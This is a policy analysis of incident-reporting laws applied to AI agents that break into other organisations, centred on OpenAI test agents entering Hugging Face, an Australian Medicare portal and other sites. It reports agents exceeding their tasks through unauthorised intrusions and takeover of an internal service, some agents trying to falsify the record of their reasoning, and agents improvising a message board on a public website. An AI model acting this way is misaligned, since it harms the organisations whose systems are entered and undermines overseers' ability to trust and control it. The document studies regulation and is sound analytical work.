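The reporting duties in the table depend mainly on what happened to systems, services and data. None of the rules requires an organisation to state that it suspects an AI agent, and the suspicion alone does not trigger a deadline or shorten one. Under CISA's proposal, an incident with a serious enough impact would generally have to be reported regardless of its cause, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. The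 National Law Review adds that an organisation would have to report a substantiated incident even if it had not confirmed the cause.

The required contents of a report also include little about AI. CIRCIA requires a description of the systems affected, the weaknesses exploited and the intruder's techniques, along with any identifying or contact information for whoever seems responsible. An AI agent could be reported under techniques, but the form would need a place to record that its operator is unknown. A GDPR notification must cover the data, the people affected, the likely consequences and the remedy, but it does not have to describe the attacker. India's list of reportable incidents mentions AI only as a target of attacks.

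CISA replaced its online form on 9 November 2026. The new version asks about the type of attack, such as malware or an insider threat, and has organisations describe what they saw using ATT&CK terms. Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, mentions a question about AI. CISA wants the form to reveal connections between attacks on different organisations. Three weeks after the change, it warned about software that runs agents against many targets. One optional question about AI, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer, would help its analysts find such cases.

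Suspecting that an AI agent was involved can still affect a report indirectly. An organisation's NIS2 early warning has to indicate whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts and whether the incident could affect other countries. Effects in other countries are more likely if the agent appears to be working on many targets at once. Malice is harder to judge, because a victim can rarely distinguish a criminal's agent from a developer's runaway test. The organisation should report the unauthorised access and leave intent open.

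An attacker's use of an AI agent may affect the likely consequences that an organisation describes in a GDPR notification. An agent sends what it reads to the model that controls it, so copies of personal data may end up on an AI company's servers as well as with the attacker. An organisation that has reason to suspect this should say so in the notification, since the authority might be able to get those copies deleted once investigators have what they need.

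CIRCIA also requires CISA to consider the "sophistication or novelty" of the tactics when it defines reportable incidents, so a future rule could make some attacks by agents reportable when similar attacks by people would not be. That would be a mistake while responders have no measured error rate for recognising agents, because organisations would face different duties based on a guess. CIRCIA's duty to update reports is more promising. If an organisation reports an unknown intruder and later learns that an AI developer's test was responsible, that is probably "substantial new or different information", though CISA still has to settle the definition.

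CIRCIA also excludes intrusions carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, such as a commissioned security test. A developer's test that escapes into someone else's network would not qualify for this exclusion, even if its purpose was harmless, because the network's owner did not request it.

### Healey's argument: start with the decision

Healey (2026) takes a different approach to deadlines in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, published on the law and policy site Lawfare on 12 November 2026. Healey argues that governments should first work out why they need a report: "What actions and decisions is such information supposed to drive?" The answer should determine the report's deadline and fields. If nobody can name a decision that depends on having a fact within 72 hours, there is little reason to demand it by then.

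The argument is persuasive partly because CIRCIA already serves purposes with very different timescales. CISA is supposed to warn other potential victims, but it also has to brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and on trends in attackers' techniques. A single 72-hour deadline is too slow for warnings, which are useless after an attack, and faster than the briefings need, since they lose almost nothing if a report comes in a week late.

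The next table applies Healey's test to attacks by AI agents. The times are rough judgements, not legal limits.

| Decision | When the information is useful | What the recipient needs | Value of knowing that an agent is suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other targets | Within hours | How the intruder got in, indicators of compromise, whether the attack continues | Moderate: other targets can expect it to change methods quickly |
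| Ask an AI developer to stop an agent and keep its records | Hours to days | Times, addresses and any clues to the model | Essential |
| Send expert help | Within a day or so | Which services are down and what the organisation cannot handle alone | Small |
| Find the cause and the culprit | Weeks | Preserved logs and a full timeline | High |
| Count incidents and revise the rules | Months | Consistent categories and corrected facts | High, if the report includes the level of confidence |

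The best reason to mention a suspected AI agent early is that its developer can then be asked to stop it. A developer that recognises its own agent can stop it everywhere, whereas blocking an address protects only one network. The decision to warn others also requires information within hours, but it depends little on who or what the intruder is. An organisation can describe a stolen credential or an exposed server in two sentences and report the cause later.

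A weakness of Healey's test is that authorities do not always know in advance what they will need. An odd detail in one report may mean something only when a similar one arrives from another company. If each agency could demand only the facts tied to a decision it had already planned, some of those details would never reach it. That is a reason to keep an optional free-text box and to require organisations to preserve evidence, but not a good reason to demand everything in the first few days. CISA's proposal would require organisations to keep records about reported incidents, including logs, for two years.

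### How much a shorter deadline would help

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Moore argues that a government that learns of an attack late loses the time it needs to share technical details with others. This argument is stronger for attacks by AI agents, because agents can work on many targets at once and move fast within each one. At Hugging Face, they controlled several clusters within 13 hours.

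But a reporting deadline shortens only part of the delay. Suppose an attacker's agents enter a new organisation every three hours, the first victim reports right at the deadline, and the authority's warning immediately stops all further intrusions.

| First victim notices after | Organisations entered, with a 6-hour deadline | Organisations entered, with a 72-hour deadline | Reduction from the shorter deadline |
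|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 | 28 | 79% |
| 10 days | 82 | 104 | 21% |

The shorter deadline spares 22 organisations in both cases. When detection takes ten days, however, most of the damage is done before the deadline starts running, and better detection would help far more. The example also overstates the benefit of both deadlines, because real warnings take time to write and many recipients ignore them. If governments shortened deadlines without speeding up their own warnings, victims would have to rush out reports that then wait in a queue.

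### What early reports cost

Industry groups have long resisted very short deadlines. In testimony to a US House committee, Miller (2021) asked for a deadline of at least 72 hours and a duty to report only verified intrusions. In *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, Wiley argues that 24 hours is often too little time to report facts reliably, because companies are still checking logs and working out what they lost. British firms seem to have similar doubts, judging by SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*. The problem these sources describe is real, although they speak for companies that would have to report.

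Rushed reports may contain more errors when the attacker is an AI agent, because agents can fill logs with invented text and pointless commands. Such a report might include an indicator of compromise unrelated to the attack. The July agents also sent traffic through ordinary public web services, so a hasty warning to block every address they used could have cut off legitimate users. An authority that circulates a false indicator has to get a correction to everyone who received it.

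A wrong guess about the model behind an attack does less damage in a confidential report than in public, but it can still lead investigators to the wrong company. Hugging Face guessed wrongly about the type of model three days after cutting off the agents, so a longer deadline would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. A form that separates observations from suspicions would probably have helped more.

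Reporting also takes people away from containment, and filling in the form is only a small part of the work. The official estimate for CISA's new form is 30 minutes, including time to gather information. That seems too low for a serious intrusion, where lawyers and executives will want to check every answer and the few engineers working on containment have to supply the facts. CIRCIA lets an incident response company, insurer or law firm submit a report on the victim's behalf. This reduces the writing, but the victim's staff still have to brief whoever submits it.

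Limiting the duty to verified intrusions would reduce false reports, but verification can take most of the time in which a warning would be useful. CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" is a sensible middle threshold for a full report. A lower one makes sense for an early warning, if the authority treats the warning as provisional and does not punish honest mistakes. Miller also wanted to exclude outside vendors and providers from the duty. In an AI-driven incident, that could leave out the AI developer, which may have the best evidence.

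### Twenty-two agencies and thirteen forms

Many organisations also have to report the same incident several times. Healey quotes federal figures from September 2023 showing that 22 US agencies required incident reports, using 13 separate forms and 10 websites. Only three of the 22 accepted another agency's form. These figures exclude state data-breach laws and foreign rules such as NIS2 and India's six-hour deadline, which Healey considers especially onerous.

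Governments have been trying to reduce the overlap for years. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that the Department of Homeland Security made four recommendations to agencies and three proposals to Congress on duplicate reporting. Two years later, representatives of three critical sectors still complained to the GAO about conflicting and redundant rules (Geller, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

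CIRCIA exempts an organisation from reporting to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only once CISA and that agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share reports. Until then, the organisation has to report to both. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal includes a single entry point for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws.

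Healey thinks harmonisation will fail until governments know what information they need. This seems right for the deadlines and contents of reports, since a data protection authority and a team warning power companies need different things at different times. But agencies could share a website, an incident number and a set of basic facts without first agreeing on why they want those facts. The shared number would be especially useful for AI-driven incidents, because one agent may break into several organisations that report to different regulators.

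### Reports in stages

Staged reporting, which NIS2 and DORA already use, gives an authority an early warning and lets the attacked organisation explain the incident later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also distinguishes a high-level early warning from fuller reporting and from the exchange of technical details. It wants that exchange to remain voluntary and confidential because it thinks companies share less when the law compels them, particularly if they lack legal protection.

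An early warning about a suspected AI agent should fit on one page. It should say how the intruder got in and whether the attack is continuing, list any indicators the team has checked, and name a contact who can answer questions. It could also rate AI involvement on a scale from "unknown" to "confirmed". The organisation should send the warning as soon as it has something another defender could use. In the US, the early warning would have to be voluntary because of the 72-hour limit in the statute, but CISA already accepts voluntary reports without requiring the sender to sign in.

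The 72-hour report could add the systems affected, the techniques used and any behaviour that made the organisation suspect an AI agent. A final report after about a month would cover the root cause, which model was involved, if known, and how far people directed it. A month may not be enough. OpenAI published its technical report 44 days after Hugging Face cut off its agents, and an organisation whose attacker used an open-weight model may never learn much more. The reporting process therefore needs to allow a case to be closed with some questions unanswered, and reopened if a developer comes forward later.

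Each update should show what has changed since the last one and replace the old answer in the authority's statistics. Otherwise, an intrusion first attributed to a suspected criminal could still be counted as malicious use after a developer had admitted it was an accident.

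## Reporting duties of AI developers

An AI developer whose agent breaks into another company has reporting duties separate from those of the affected organisation. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The US state laws therefore almost never cover an agent that steals passwords and hurts nobody. In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether a developer must report such an intrusion.

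### Who reports, to whom and by when

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

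New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions almost word for word but cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its present form through an amendment signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Both acts take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the Illinois duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the reporting section has no later start date.

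The EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the computing threshold for this duty at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, though the AI Office can grant waivers. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities.

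| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers whose models have a link to the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | 1 January 2027 |
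| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Article 55, EU | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73, EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases | August 2026, as announced in September 2025 |

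The state laws put the duty to report on whoever trained the model, not whoever was running it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written for the think tank CEPA, describes a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Under laws of this type, only Google could have a duty to report. If the laboratory said nothing, Google might not find out about the hacks, in which case its reporting deadline would never start.

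The penalties for large frontier developers are small relative to their revenue. California can fine a large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but these fines do not apply to them.

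Article 73 will rarely matter for intrusions by agents. A hacking test is not a high-risk system under the act, although an agent built into the controls of a power station might be. Even then, the duty could be narrow. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission proposes that companies already covered by equivalent rules, such as NIS2, report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the draft guidance does not address the Article 55 duty.

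### The Code of Practice and its five-day deadline

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Those deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
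|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The order seems to rank incidents by how much an authority can still do about them, which would explain why a hacked server comes before a death. A cyberattack may be spreading to other organisations while the developer writes its report.

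Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that considers a causal link reasonably likely has to report without waiting for proof. It then has to update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer can cover several similar incidents in one report, so it would not have to file separately for each of the hundreds of agents in a runaway test.

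The reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report. OpenAI, for example, knew of the intrusion by 17 July but did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July. Signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases, so a regulator could criticise one that never checked. But no deadline runs from when a careful developer should have known. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois come closer to that standard, because they start once the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion.

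### An intrusion that injures nobody

Suppose an agent enters a company's systems and copies some files, but causes no death, injury or large loss. The next table compares this case with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No |
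| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the agent also did this |

Intangible property counts toward the billion-dollar threshold, so stolen source code can be included, but an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly confirms that a fall in a company's share price does not count. An agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone would not reach the threshold. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would also fall short if nobody was hurt. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting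 the same theft.

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, and it is the best argument for treating the July intrusion as reportable in California. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the record of how they reached an answer. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. A regulator would still have to show that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. This is harder to show because OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, which seems right.

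The 24-hour rule does not close the gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life, so on a literal reading it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. An agent that had taken over a hospital's ventilators but had not yet harmed a patient might not trigger it. The statute should not depend on developers calling the police voluntarily, even though a sensible developer would.

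The state definitions also count a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 had caused $2 billion of damage, Anthropic could have argued that it did not count, because people had directed it at important moments.

New York briefly had a reporting trigger that suited unintended intrusions much better. As Willkie (2025) summarised the bill, a "safety incident" included any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One kind listed in the New York State Senate's earlier text was a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested. The July agents did that, and their takeover of production systems would have been reasonable evidence of increased risk. New York replaced the definition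 with California's before the act took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a developer now faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how developers apply these definitions, because California exempts the reports from public-records requests. The first official information will be anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In all three states, members of the public, including affected organisations, can also report critical safety incidents. The authorities must review developers' reports but do not have to review those from the public.

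### Whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion in the EU

OpenAI reported the July Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), published on the law and policy site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta write that the act's definition arguably would not cover the incident. They link to the Lawfare article in support, although its summary describes the incident as reportable.

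The simplest argument for a duty to report starts with the Code, which OpenAI signed. It explicitly lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches with a five-day reporting deadline. Most security teams would call the takeover of several production clusters serious. The Commission has also stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

The argument against treating every serious cybersecurity breach as reportable starts with the act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out, and the Code's glossary provides that the act's definitions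 prevail over any competing interpretation. On this view, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that are already serious incidents for some other reason.

Even under the narrow definition, two items might cover an intrusion like the one in July. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure and replace a large number of credentials, which could count as serious harm to property. Access to personal data might also qualify, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. This could produce odd results, because an agent that read one small customer database might cause a reportable incident while one that copied a company's entire source code might not. In July the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to benchmarks, so the property argument is stronger.

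A developer could also object that the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption means the act does not cover testing. The exemption fits OpenAI's internal research prototype well but GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI contrasted Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already out. An escape involving only unreleased prototypes would be the hardest case for the AI Office. Signatories to the Code commit to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but a lawyer for the developer would again reply that the act's definitions prevail.

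On balance, a company that has signed the Code should treat a serious intrusion by its agents as reportable, since it promised to and the wording is fairly plain. The Commission may not be able to punish a company for failing to report, however, because the narrow reading has a real chance of prevailing. The Commission could settle much of this by extending its draft guidance on serious incidents to Article 55, but if the act's own definition is too narrow, only an amendment would fix it.

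### RubyGems and the AI Office's requests

The uncertainty has already had practical effects. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

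OpenAI said that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. If that account is complete, there was no breach and probably nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted a cyberattack, but an attempt that achieved nothing may not meet the Code's requirement that it "led to" a serious breach. Near misses appear in the Code only as background to a serious incident or as a reason to update a model's safety documentation.

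The dispute is therefore partly about evidence, and the company that decides whether to report also has the most evidence. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly, since it reported only the most serious case. That is a fair inference from three cases, though the Commission spokesperson did not call the missing RubyGems report a violation. Earlier in September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

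The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the three topics in the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, she repeated that the office had "started enforcing these rules", without naming any company.

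Press accounts differ on whether the AI Office's requests amount to an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, including three that an Anthropic model had accessed without authorisation. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent its requests. Constantin attributed all of this to Euronews and noted that The Next Web had not verified it. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had "opened an investigation".

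The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it has sent requests for information to leading developers. Euronews names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. None of these accounts, the latest from 30 November 2026, reports that the Commission has opened formal proceedings or accused either company of breaking the act. "The AI Office is investigating" is accurate if it means that officials are asking questions, but would be misleading if it implied a formal legal case.

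### Proposals for a US federal rule

Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires developers to report breakouts. Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA include notifying the government, but no company has to follow them.

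*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the administration wants a single light national law to replace state ones. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would override existing and future state AI laws. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. CSIS also reports that core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. It finds that state and international rules agree mainly that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

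If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, it would remove California's only mandatory reporting duty and the two due to start in January in New York and Illinois. All three laws allow developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least roughly as strict and the state has designated it. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

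A federal duty modelled on the state laws would use their definition, so it would not cover intrusions like the one in July either. Adding another set of deadlines would achieve little unless more kinds of incident had to be reported.

### Would a wider trigger flood the authorities?

The main objection to a wider trigger is the volume of reports. Agents often work around restrictions, so a duty to report every uninstructed action could overwhelm a small office with trivial cases. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, to review every report a developer files. More reports would not necessarily help it identify a dangerous case.

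This is a good argument against some wide triggers. The federal agencies' "control incident" is a useful category for a company's internal records, but it includes events that have no effect outside the company. Under New York's former wording, companies could argue for weeks about what counts as demonstrable evidence of increased risk, and cautious companies would report too much while others reported nothing.

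A narrower option would be to require a report whenever a developer's agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems without being instructed to. The cases made public in 2026 suggest that this would produce few reports. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, accounts on four other services and an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic's model entered three organisations and Gemini entered another three, bringing the total to 12. Even if only one case in ten became public, the total would be 120, which is fewer than CISA expects to receive in three days under its planned rule for critical infrastructure, at 52 reports a day. Developers could also group related intrusions, as the EU Code already allows, which would reduce the number further.

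The estimate could prove too low, since companies are running more agents every month. Such a trigger would also leave out malicious use. Developers see so many attempts by customers to misuse their models that reporting each one could overwhelm an authority, so periodic totals and prompt reports of successful intrusions seem more practical. Large developers in all three states will already be sending quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and they could include near misses in those summaries.

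A duty to report discovered incidents gives developers a reason not to look for them, which is a stronger objection than the volume of reports. A company that keeps few logs will find few incidents to report. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to search outside sources, which can reveal incidents, as independent researchers did in the RubyGems case without OpenAI's help. New York and Illinois start the reporting deadline when the developer learns the relevant facts, which also makes it riskier to leave an alert unread. Neither measure helps if the logs were never kept, so a reporting duty should be paired with a duty to keep records.

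Companies may also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. The Commission maintains that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. So far the AI Office has had too few reports rather than too many, judging by officials' appeals in September for companies to take reporting more seriously.

### The July dates against each clock

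The next table applies the deadlines for developers and attacked organisations to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face is assumed to have become aware of the intrusion on 13 July, when staff cut off the agents, and OpenAI on 20 July, when the two companies compared credentials. All days are calendar days.

| Who | Rule | Clock starts | First deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
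| Hugging Face | CERT-In directions, India, 6 hours | 13 July | 13 July | Only if the directions cover its business in India |
| Hugging Face | NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | 13 July | 14 July | Possibly, if it is a covered provider and the incident was "significant" |
| Hugging Face | NIS2 fuller notification, 72 hours | 13 July | 16 July | As above |
| Hugging Face | GDPR, 72 hours | 13 July | 16 July | Only for a breach of personal data likely to put people at risk |
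| Hugging Face | CIRCIA, US, 72 hours | 13 July | 16 July | No: CISA had not issued the final rule |
| Hugging Face | DORA, EU | None | None | No: it is not a financial firm |
| OpenAI | SB 53, danger to life, 24 hours | 20 July | 21 July | No: nothing suggests a danger to life |
| OpenAI | EU Code, critical infrastructure, 2 days | 20 July | 22 July | No: nothing suggests disruption of this kind |
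| OpenAI | RAISE Act and SB 315, 72 hours | 20 July | 23 July | No: neither reporting duty had started, and the definition would probably exclude the case |
| OpenAI | EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 20 July | 25 July | Yes on the Code's wording; disputed under the act |
| OpenAI | Article 55, EU | 20 July | No fixed date | Disputed |
| OpenAI | SB 53, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August | Probably not: in force, but the definition is too narrow |
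| OpenAI | EU Code, serious harm to property, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August | Only if the damage counts as serious |
| OpenAI | Article 73, EU | None | None | No: the test was not a high-risk system |

The EU Code's five-day deadline is the most likely of these to have applied, and it expired a week before the AI Office could enforce it. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the intrusion but does not give the date, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. If it filed on 25 July, the first update would have been due by 22 August. If the incident counts as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the model, the final report would have been due by 27 September. California's deadline would have fallen two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

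Every deadline for Hugging Face's first report would have passed before OpenAI knew it was involved. An authority could have received one company's report about an unknown agent on 16 July and the other company's report about an escaped test on 25 July, perhaps through different offices. Someone would then have had to notice that the two reports described the same event.

Counting from a different event could move some of these dates considerably. If a regulator counted from Hugging Face's automated alert on Saturday 11 July, the NIS2 early warning would have been due on Sunday, before anyone at the company had responded. OpenAI's reporting period could also have started much earlier, on 5 July, when its responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The Code's wording does not limit serious cybersecurity breaches to other organisations' systems. OpenAI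 could have argued that a fault it fixed in a day was not serious, and it might have been right. But if the takeover counted, the initial report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. By then OpenAI had restarted its tests, and the report would have had to describe how its agents had taken over the service and what it was doing to stop them.

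## Telling organisations that an AI agent has entered their systems

A developer can report an intrusion to the authorities without telling the organisation whose systems its agent entered. That organisation needs to know about the intrusion so that it can patch its servers and replace stolen passwords, which the authorities cannot do for it. Hugging Face found its intruder without help. But when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the agency that runs the portal seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it in September.

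The agency needed the facts to fix the weakness, check whether anyone else had used it and decide which credentials to replace. The notice may also start an affected organisation's own reporting deadlines, when the organisation knows little beyond what the notice contains.

Authorities will not always be able to tell an organisation about an intrusion, because they may not know about it themselves. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. It adds that Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

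### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and first tried, unsuccessfully, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 am Australian eastern time on Friday 19 June, the model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, possibly because it was still 18 June in the United States.

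OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that followed the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" that let the model run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

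The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began validating the vulnerability on Monday. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

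The agency confirmed the intrusion 88 days after it happened. About 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion, and at least another 29 before it emailed the agency, which took five days to read and check the email. Faster detection would have saved the most time, but it would have required finding one episode among billions of runs. OpenAI could have saved the 29 days much more easily by sending the email sooner.

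It is still unclear how serious the intrusion was. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, summarises an analysis by the news site The Record. An upgrade in March 2025 had opened the portal to guests, and the site's own code sent queries to an address that required no login. The files the model wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had long created whenever a visitor requested a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was unclear whether this was a hack at all.

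That analysis came out before 28 September, when OpenAI gave a fuller account and said that the model had run commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Guest access alone would not explain how the model got the credentials. OpenAI maintains that the model saw no individual records, and the government has said it believes this too, but neither has released the agent's logs.

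OpenAI gave the September account as part of an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and that it "should have handled our response better". It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, and set up an Australian taskforce that should finish by the end of the year. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee.

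### Delays in other cases

The Medicare portal was one of several sites in OpenAI's review. OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian Department of Health on the same day, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth Australian government site.

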